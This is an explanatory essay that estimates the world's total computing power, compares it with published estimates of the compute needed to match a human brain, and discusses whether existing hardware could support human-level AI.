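# Could existing internet-scale computing support human-level AI? Total compute and usable compute

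## The question and the terms needed to ask it

The internet connects billions of computers, from phones to warehouses full of specialised AI chips. Their combined computing speed is far higher than most estimates for one human brain. Here, human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a capable human can. The question is whether, given the right software, there is enough existing hardware to support such an AI, and whether anyone could put enough of it to work on one system. The answer affects how soon human-level AI could arrive, and how widely it could spread, once somebody works out how to build it.

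### The world's computers against one brain

In 2011 the social scientist Martin Hilbert and the information scientist Priscila López published an inventory of the world's information technology in *Science*. They estimated that in 2007 all the world's general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. History of Information's *Hilbert & López Study* quotes their conclusion that this total was "in the same ballpark area" as the maximum number of nerve impulses per second in one human brain, which they took to be 10^17.

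The two numbers are only roughly comparable, since the larger is 64 times the smaller. Hilbert has also described the larger number as the nerve impulses of 64 people, and he says the world's computers matched a single brain in 1999. The writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In The Technium's *Dimensions of the One Machine*, he treated the PCs, phones and servers of 2007 as one planetary computer, compared its transistors to the brain's neurons and its web links to the brain's synapses, and rated the whole at one "HB", for human brain. He expected it to overtake the processing power of all humanity between 2020 and 2040.

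The comparison is appealing because it needs only two numbers, the computing capacity of the world's machines and that of a human brain. The machines' capacity grew by 58 percent a year in Hilbert and López's count, while the brain's stayed the same. If the world owned one brain's worth of computing in 1999 and 64 brains' worth eight years later, it seems at first that a shortage of hardware can hardly be what keeps us from human-level AI.

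The two totals are in different units, instructions and nerve impulses. An instruction is one step in a processor's program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A nerve impulse is a pulse of voltage that runs along a neuron to thousands of synapses, and at each one it makes another neuron more or less likely to fire. Comparing the totals requires a separate estimate of how many instructions would do the work of one impulse. The number might be less than one if much of the brain's firing is redundant, or in the thousands if the chemistry inside the cell matters to the result.

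Even the 10^17 figure depends on what is counted. A common textbook-style estimate gives the brain 10^11 neurons, each firing about 100 times a second, which makes 10^13 impulses per second. Getting near 10^17 presumably requires counting each impulse again at every synapse it reaches. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle discussed this difficulty in *Brain limits* (Merkle, 1989). He thought that neither of the usual measures of a computer's speed quite suited the brain, and suggested counting synapse operations instead.

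In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, Hilbert and López (2012) counted instructions because statistics for the 1980s and 1990s were plentiful in that form, and they don't claim that this unit is better in theory. They add that the same million instructions per second could do things in 2007 that it could not do in 1986, because programmers had found better algorithms. They equate an algorithm that runs twice as fast with about a year and a half of hardware progress.

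The other problem is that the computers were not one machine. Hilbert and López counted videogame consoles and pocket calculators as general-purpose computers, and they added up the devices' maximum capacity, regardless of how people were using them. The total of 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second doesn't measure communication between devices, and it includes pocket calculators that had no way to exchange data. A brain's neurons, by contrast, are already wired together. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research project AI Impacts, argues that this wiring makes up a large part of the cost of any big computer, because the number of connections needed for quick communication grows faster than the number of processors.

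### Work, speed and precision

Unlike Hilbert and López, writers on AI hardware mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed, like miles and miles per hour. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" with a capital S often means FLOP per second.

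The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a legal threshold that models cross when their training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold measures the total amount of work, regardless of how fast it is done. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to do that much work. Ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days if they shared the work perfectly.

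A chip's speed also depends on its precision, which is the number of bits (zeros and ones) it uses to represent each number. Precision typically ranges from 4 to 64 bits, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. More bits make arithmetic more exact but require more storage and circuitry. AI developers have found that their models work well with less exact numbers, so they have moved steadily towards fewer bits.

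A chip's speed in FLOP/s depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it uses. NVIDIA lists the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, at 67 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, these speeds are halved (NVIDIA, 2024), to about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits. The 8-bit speed is still about thirty times the 64-bit speed. Anyone who adds up FLOP/s from several sources without checking the precision can therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

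To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of the H100. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Using 16-bit speeds would change little in most cases, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed on every chip. An H100e can therefore stand for roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It relies on specifications rather than measured performance, and it includes chips that have been delivered but not yet installed.

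Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google holds around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 20 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, not counting home PCs and phones.

### Training a model and running it

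A modern AI system consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training finds good values for the parameters by adjusting them little by little over a huge number of examples or attempts. Developers do this once per model, so the natural measure of training is total work, in FLOP. Running the finished model, called inference, continues for as long as anyone uses it. Inference requires a high enough rate of computation, in FLOP/s, to answer at a tolerable pace, along with enough memory to hold the parameters and enough bandwidth to move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

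Memory and bandwidth matter enough that FLOP/s alone is a poor measure of the capacity to run AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

The world's total compute is a speed, so we can compare it directly with the speed needed to run a system. To compare it with a training requirement, we must first specify how long the developer is willing to wait. At 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, a hundred days yields about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, which is the most a training run of that length could use. Estimates of the brain's computing speed are relevant to running a human-level system, but they do not directly give the amount of computation needed to train one.

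### What counts as human-level

The hardware requirement depends on how human-level AI is defined. If beating the best human at one demanding intellectual task were enough, the answer would already be yes, because a computer did that at chess in 1997. Joseph Carlsmith set a stricter standard in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he asked how much computing power would match the brain at any cognitive task. The working definition here falls between the two, requiring nearly all the cognitive work a capable human can do. It could require less hardware than Carlsmith's standard, since the last few abilities might need the most computing power.

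Superintelligence is a stricter standard still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) explicitly leaves open what it might be made of, and "an ensemble of networked computers" is one possibility. But Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

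That remark matters for networked machines. Suppose a million home computers could jointly run a human-level model but took a week to produce each sentence. They would meet a definition based only on the quality of the work, but not one that also required human speed, however large their combined FLOP/s. The working definition implies something near human speed, because a colleague who needs a week per sentence can't do most jobs. It also requires only one such system, whereas a workforce of millions would need far more hardware.

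### The argument

With the terms in place, the reasoning behind the 2007 comparison and its many successors goes like this:

1. The world's networked machines hold a total computing power of T.
2. Human-level AI needs computing power of R.
3. T exceeds R.
4. A developer could bring T, or enough of it, to bear on one system.
5. So existing computing could support human-level AI.

"Could support" means that enough hardware exists, whether or not anyone knows what program to run on it. R has one value for training and another for running, and both depend on the software, since a better algorithm does the same job with fewer operations. R is much smaller if it means the requirement of the best program anyone could ever write than if it means the requirement of the methods developers use today. Two people who define R differently can therefore disagree about the conclusion while agreeing on every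 fact about chips.

People usually leave the fourth step unstated. They show that T is bigger than R and go straight to the conclusion, as if the world's computers had a single owner and a single power switch. For training, the full condition looks more like this:

a × u × T × t ≥ R

Here a is the share of the total that one developer can obtain, u is the fraction of the rated speed that goes to useful work when the chips have to run together, and t is the length of the training run. Both a and u are below one, and either could be very small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions, and the group maintains separate estimates for each.

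Skipping the fourth step can be reasonable, because the words "or enough of it" can make it very easy to satisfy. Bostrom's estimates for the brain ran from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. If the top figure is right, and if his operations can be treated as FLOP, which is uncertain, then about a hundred H100s have the raw speed to run one human-level system. Many organisations own that many, so the world total hardly matters for running one. The fourth step matters for training, because a training run may need so much work that only a sizeable share of the world's chips, working closely together for months, could finish it in time.

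Early forecasters noticed the gap between computing that exists and computing that someone can use. In December 1997, when Bostrom was writing, the fastest supercomputer could perform 1.5 trillion operations per second. One project hoped to get 10 trillion, nearly seven times as many, from the internet by having a hundred thousand volunteers install a screen saver. Bostrom noted that this approach works best for jobs that split easily into independent pieces, like searching for the key to a code. He thought brain simulations might also split fairly easily, which could make huge simulations over the internet feasible, but he still based his forecast on single supercomputers.

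Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach his lower estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008, but he added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to machines of that class. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed that estimate on schedule, reaching 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. The machine was at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In a postscript that month, Bostrom noted that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough.

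## Total compute: how much computing power networked machines hold

Researchers have to estimate T, the total in the argument above, because nobody keeps a register of the world's computers. They have done this by counting devices, tracking spending on hardware, and tallying sales of AI chips. Their estimates range from about 10^20 to a few times 10^22 operations per second. Most of that spread is real growth between 2007 and 2026, but some comes from disagreement about which machines and which kind of arithmetic to count.

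### Counting devices

The figure of 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second for 2007 covers only general-purpose computers, whose owners decide what to run on them. Hilbert and López also counted chips that do one job inside another machine: the microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, the signal processors in modems and CD players, and the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw the picture on a screen. Adding these raises the 2007 total to 1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second, about thirty times as much. General-purpose computers' share of the world's computing capacity fell from 41 percent in 1986 to 3 percent in 2007.

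To make an inventory like this, researchers multiply the number of devices of each kind by a typical speed and add up the results. Most of the work is finding the numbers, and Hilbert and López used about 300 sources for computing alone. They regard their list of general-purpose computers as complete, but special-purpose chips are so varied that they covered only three prominent families. So 2 × 10^20 is probably somewhat low as a total for all computing devices.

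But this total is much higher than the computing power that could have run an AI in 2007. Graphics chips had made up the largest part of it since the 1990s, and in 2007 few programmers could use them for anything except drawing images. Microcontrollers, such as those in ovens, were even less useful. Graphics chips became important for AI later because their many small circuits work in parallel, which suits the arithmetic of AI models. The H100, for example, is descended from gaming cards.

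Hilbert and López found that general-purpose capacity grew by 61 percent a year between 1986 and 2007, and special-purpose capacity by 86 percent. In February 2014, the researcher Vipul Naik started from their data and guessed that all the world's computers running at full capacity could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. The lower end roughly matches the trend, since seven more years of growth at 86 percent would have turned 2 × 10^20 into 1.5 × 10^22.

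### Following the money

AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* argues that Naik's range is too high because the hardware would have cost too much. In 2015 the cheapest computing power came from graphics cards, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 a year if a card lasts three years. At that price, Naik's lower figure of 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost at least $10 trillion a year, around 13 percent of a gross world product of about $80 trillion. The upper figure would have cost 1,300 percent of gross world product.

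AI Impacts considered even 13 percent implausible. The check is fairly convincing because it prices every machine in the world at the cheapest market rate, an assumption that favours Naik. It also shows that a growth rate can be badly misleading when nobody checks who is paying for the machines.

AI Impacts then used the same ingredients to make its own estimate:

capacity = yearly spending × FLOP/s per dollar × years of life

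It estimated that the world spent $300 billion to $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the world spent the same amount in each of the two previous years, and all of this hardware was still in use, the total comes to 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts considered several weaknesses in these assumptions. Spending was probably lower in earlier years, and many buyers don't choose the cheapest hardware, so the true total could be smaller. But some machines last longer than three years, which would raise it. AI Impacts guessed that these corrections together would reduce the estimate by less than a factor of four, and lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19. But Hilbert and López had already found 2 × 10^20 for 2007, and capacity was unlikely to have shrunk since. AI Impacts therefore raised the bottom to that figure,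 giving a final range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 for the end of 2015.

That last step treats one instruction as one FLOP, which is a rough conversion. The spending figures are rough too. AI Impacts found two forecasts from the data company Statista, $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013, which suggests that they defined hardware differently. The result also implies that capacity had grown by 0 to 25 percent a year since 2007, far below the earlier rates. AI Impacts called this surprising and did not know the cause. It has since added a notice that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

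A later estimate, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), applies the spending method to graphics chips (GPUs) and to TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For each year, it multiplies the size of the GPU market by the FLOP/s a dollar bought, then subtracts the chips likely to have failed, assuming an average life of six years. The result is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 × 10^21 to 7.8 × 10^21. TPUs contribute less than one percent of the total.

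The market figures come from consulting firms whose full reports are behind a paywall, so it isn't clear which chips they cover. A sample from one report includes the graphics circuits built into Apple's products. If the others do the same, the 4 × 10^21 covers laptops and phones as well as gaming cards and data centres. As a sanity check, AI Impacts estimates that training PaLM, a large Google language model of 2022, would have occupied about 0.01 percent of this capacity for 64 days. That share seems reasonable, but it would still seem reasonable if the total were several times larger or smaller.

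### Counting AI chips sold

AI chips are better documented than computers in general, because a few companies make most of them and report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the number of chips from this revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI takes the reported revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using the company's comments on its earnings, and then divides each share by an average price. For Google, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and an estimate of what each chip costs to produce.

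Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a partial check of Epoch AI's estimates. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped, outside China, 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent below Huang's figure, and since one Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, the error could exceed a million H100e, which is tolerable in a total of 20 million. The estimates for Amazon's chips rest on much less evidence, and Epoch AI says the top of most of its 90 percent confidence intervals is about twice the bottom.

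According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI chips was about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as large as a year before. This is a count of chips sold, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other makers. Omitting earlier sales makes the total too low, and including retired chips makes it too high, but both errors are small because sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly affect the total.

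Not all of those chips were running by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were operating then if chips start running one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they start after two quarters.

This short delay makes a large difference because the stock is growing quickly. If the stock multiplies by g each year and chips start running L years after they are sold, the fraction in operation is g^(−L). When g is 3, a three-month delay leaves 76 percent of the stock running and a six-month delay leaves 58 percent, close to what Epoch AI gets from actual quarterly sales. If the stock grew by 10 percent a year, the same delays would leave about 98 and 95 percent running.

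There is little evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a chip goes to a server manufacturer, well before it reaches a company like CoreWeave. Limited electricity could also add to the delay. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors.

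### Growth and the total in late 2026

Published growth rates for AI computing differ mainly because they cover different years. Epoch AI earlier estimated that computing power from Nvidia's chips alone had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. Using data to late 2025, it then fitted a trend to the computing power sold each quarter by all the major makers, which gave growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1). That period included the boom after ChatGPT, when sales grew about sixfold in one year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly sales had been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

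The highest recent figure for the world's deployed AI compute is about 44 million H100e, calculated from numbers in the trade newspaper DigiTimes. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch AI data on more than 60 very large data centres, which together held about 12 million H100e as of July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of the world total. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives the 44 million.

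Epoch AI's sales figures point to a lower number for July. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sellers, puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5 percent of the total, so all the makers together sold about 4.5 million. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, or 26 percent a quarter, sales would have been about 5.7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2026, 7.1 million in the second and 9 million in the third. Adding these to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 gives 33 million by mid-2026 and 42 million by the end of September.

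Two other figures fit this projection. If the 2.6-fold yearly growth in 8-bit compute mentioned earlier was for the year ending in September 2026, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 would have become about 42 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what Voronoi shows for Google at the end of 2025. Sales also double over those three quarters in the projection, although almost all the growth in the TPU figures came in the last quarter.

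So 44 million looks too high for chips in operation in July. The figure of 12 million H100e most likely includes sites still under construction, which Liang's wording allows. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 26 million H100e were in operation at mid-year, and 27 percent of that is 7 million. With a delay of one or two quarters, 26 to 33 million of the 42 million H100e sold by the end of September were in operation by then, which is 2.6 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

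The world's computing power is now well above Naik's lower figure, which the world could not have paid for in 2014. According to the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, AI chips alone passed 10^22 FLOP/s in about the second quarter of 2025. At $25,000 per H100, that much computing power costs $250 billion, compared with $30 trillion at 2015 prices. But much of the fall comes from the switch to lower-precision arithmetic. At ordinary 32-bit precision, an H100 performs only about 67 trillion FLOP/s, so a dollar buys roughly eight times as much computing power as it did in 2015, rather than 120 times.

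Comparing spending with world product is still useful for judging future growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world product, and Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. To keep sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to nearly double annually. Within about four years it would reach the 13 percent of world product that AI Impacts dismissed as implausible. Either sales growth will slow before then or AI will make the world economy much larger.

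### Gaming cards, consoles, PCs and phones

Epoch AI counts chips for data centres and leaves out gaming cards, consoles, PCs, phones and the chips in cars. Hilbert and López counted consumer devices, but only up to 2007. AI Impacts' 2023 total seems to include many of them but doesn't list them separately. None of the three provides a current inventory of these devices.

Between the start of 2022 and March 2023, manufacturers sold AI chips equivalent to about 0.4 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Together, these chips provide 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, a tenth of AI Impacts' total for March 2023. The remaining computing power, roughly nine tenths of the total, was presumably in gaming cards, laptops and phones, with a small part in older data-centre chips.

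A more direct estimate multiplies the number of devices in use by a typical speed, as Hilbert and López did. The table does this for the end of 2025, using round assumptions rather than measurements for both device numbers and speeds. The speeds are for calculations with 32-bit numbers, the usual way of rating a graphics chip.

| Devices | Number in use | Typical rated speed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
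|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with a separate graphics card | 300 million | 6 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| Other PCs | 1.2 billion | 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Games consoles | 300 million | 4 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 7 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^21 |
| Embedded microcontrollers | 200 billion | 10^8 | 2 × 10^19 |

The sum is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The console row is the easiest to check because there are only a few models. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 at about 10^13 FLOP/s and had sold more than 80 million by late 2025, so that model alone accounts for at least 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The phone row is the hardest to check because an expensive new phone can be several times as fast as a cheap one, and nobody knows the average well. If the phone row is wrong by a factor of two or three and the others by somewhat less, the total could be anywhere from 3 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The central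 figure is twice AI Impacts' total for early 2023, a plausible increase after nearly three years of new phones and graphics cards.

Microcontrollers supplied most of the world's computing power until the mid-1990s. On these assumptions, they now supply well under 1 percent of the consumer total, even at 25 per person, so leaving them out of T would barely change it. Many also lack floating-point hardware, and most have no internet connection.

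### The balance between homes and data centres

The consumer total and the AI chips should be compared at the same precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, consumer devices have far more computing power, because 20 million H100s would provide only 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The H100 is about fifteen times as fast at 16 bits as at 32. Consumer chips gain much less. Many roughly double their speed, while some gaming cards with built-in AI circuits do better. If the speed of the whole consumer stock doubled, it would reach about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, roughly level with the 1.2 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^22 for the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025.

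In 2007, data centres can't have held much more than 3 percent of the world's computing capacity, because Hilbert and López counted servers and supercomputers among the general-purpose machines, which together held 3 percent. By early 2023, AI chips had about a tenth of the GPU and TPU total, and that overstates their share because it compares their 16-bit speed with a mostly 32-bit total. By September 2026, they probably had more than 60 percent of the combined total for AI chips and consumer devices. Control has also become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

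The AI chips in operation in September 2026 and the consumer devices together provide about 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, with a plausible range of 3 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^22. Servers without AI chips would add perhaps 1 percent. These figures are rated speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and a phone can't hold its top speed for long without overheating.

The total would be higher if it included the neural processors in newer phones, which do only low-precision AI arithmetic. Apple rates the one in the iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second. A billion phones at a third of that speed would add about 10^22 operations per second.

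## Compute needed to run a human-level system

Whether 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s is enough depends on R, the computing power that a human-level system needs. Nobody can measure R directly because no such system exists yet. The human brain performs at this level, so researchers ask how much ordinary computing would match it.

The most thorough attempt to estimate this compute is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the planner must first work out how many bricks would do the same job. The brain is more like the steel bridge because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers,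 so Carlsmith tried four ways of converting what the brain does into such arithmetic.

### Counting spikes

The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives most weight, adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's signalling. Its core is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which receive nerve impulses called spikes. Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That is lower than older estimates, but the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's firing rates gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

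The last factor, FLOP per spike, could be as low as one. A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate this with one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for complications, such as a synapse's effect building up and fading over some milliseconds. The total is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

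The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10^11 neurons gives the same range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slow or imprecise, add little.

Much of the disagreement among older estimates of this kind comes from different assumptions about the firing rate. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse to get his figure of 10^17. At one signal a second, the figure would be a hundred times smaller.

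The method also assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, each taking at least one FLOP. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models of them. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues used deep neural networks to imitate one neuron in detail. Based on the size of those networks, simulating a whole brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But if many neurons do nearly the same thing, a program might not need to model each one.

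Neuroscientists don't yet know which biological details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations.

### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that 10^9 calculations a second would be enough for a computer to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

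The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain depends on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a range of a thousand to a million. Applied to Moravec's estimate for the retina, this gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain. But besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Estimates based on the retina therefore differ by a factor of up to 100 million, although the newer networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

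Carlsmith also estimated the brain's compute by comparing the visual cortex with a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The program needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at a human pace of ten images a second. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that sorting images uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain, and that matching human performance would take 100 times as much compute as the program uses. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and other assumptions give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

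### Energy and communication

Landauer's principle suggests a possible upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. It says that erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. At that minimum energy per bit, a 20-watt computer could do about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased 8 bits, or about 10^19 FLOP/s with the multiplication circuits in current chips. The limit isn't strict, because the brain might work in a way that takes many FLOP to copy but erases few bits. Still, several of the experts Carlsmith asked, though not all, were quite confident that the true requirement is below the limit.

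The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts treats each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network and estimates that the brain makes 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 such steps a second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* then assumes that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as supercomputers, a little over 500 FLOP per step, which gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The comparison included only eight supercomputers, and nobody has shown that brains have the same ratio.

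Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. These are personal judgements by someone trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

None of the four methods finds the minimum compute needed. For some tasks, that minimum is clearly far below what a brain uses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that a program can beat every human at chess with much less computation than an insect's brain performs. But he also expects that for at least some human abilities, the brain is close to the best possible design and uses most of its resources. If so, human-level AI, which has to cover nearly all of our abilities, can't need far less compute than the brain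 does.

### Matching the work or copying the biology

Published estimates for the brain range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts, and a few are higher still. They differ mostly because researchers were answering different questions. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to match the brain's performance, while others estimated the compute needed to simulate its biology, which depends on how much biological detail they included.

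In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. They estimated that it would take 10^18 FLOP/s to run a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model that includes the electrical behaviour of each part of the cell, and 10^25 for one that also tracks the cell's chemistry. They put simulating the random behaviour of single molecules at 10^43. Most participants at a workshop expected a successful emulation to need a level of detail between the spiking network and the chemical model.

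Simulating a machine can take far more computing power than doing the machine's job. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gives the example of the Super Nintendo in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). This 1990 games console ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it perfectly on a PC required a 3-gigahertz processor, a thousand times as fast, but less faithful programs played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

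Similarly, 10^25 is a poor guide to R. It is more than a thousand times the number of bits the brain has the energy to erase each second, so most of the computation would presumably go into describing chemistry rather than thought. It would be relevant only if human-level AI required copying a brain in that much detail.

### A gaming card or a million chips

Estimates of the compute needed can differ by a factor of ten million, even among people who agree that performance is what matters. At the low end, Byrnes is 75 percent confident that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once developers have had a few years to refine the method. The card is rated at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

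Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's spike count but takes the lower values, 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic spikes per second, and allows one FLOP for each. He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip, without imitating neurons, and might reduce the compute by another factor of 100. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. The factor of 100 is the weakest part of the argument, because Byrnes doesn't justify it and nobody can check it until someone knows what the brain's method is.

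The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2015) gave a lower bound of about 10^21 FLOP/s. The branches through which a neuron receives its signals can produce small spikes of their own. Dettmers thinks this makes a single neuron comparable to a whole image-recognition network, so he counted the operations such a network would perform. He left out gene regulation, protein signalling and several other processes that he thinks would raise the estimate. Byrnes, writing eight years later, instead points to a model in which the same small spikes amount to a few simple logical operations, which would take much less than one FLOP per incoming spike.

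Dettmers also argued that engineers shouldn't expect to manage with less compute than the brain uses. Brains use a lot of energy, so he reasoned that evolution must have made them very efficient, and he thought it naive to expect to beat an organ whose learning method nobody understands. But evolution had to work with cells, which are slow. Dettmers estimated that almost all the brain's computation happens in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum exists largely to compensate for slow nerve signals, a problem chips don't have. A few people born without a cerebellum have learned to walk and talk, though late and unsteadily.

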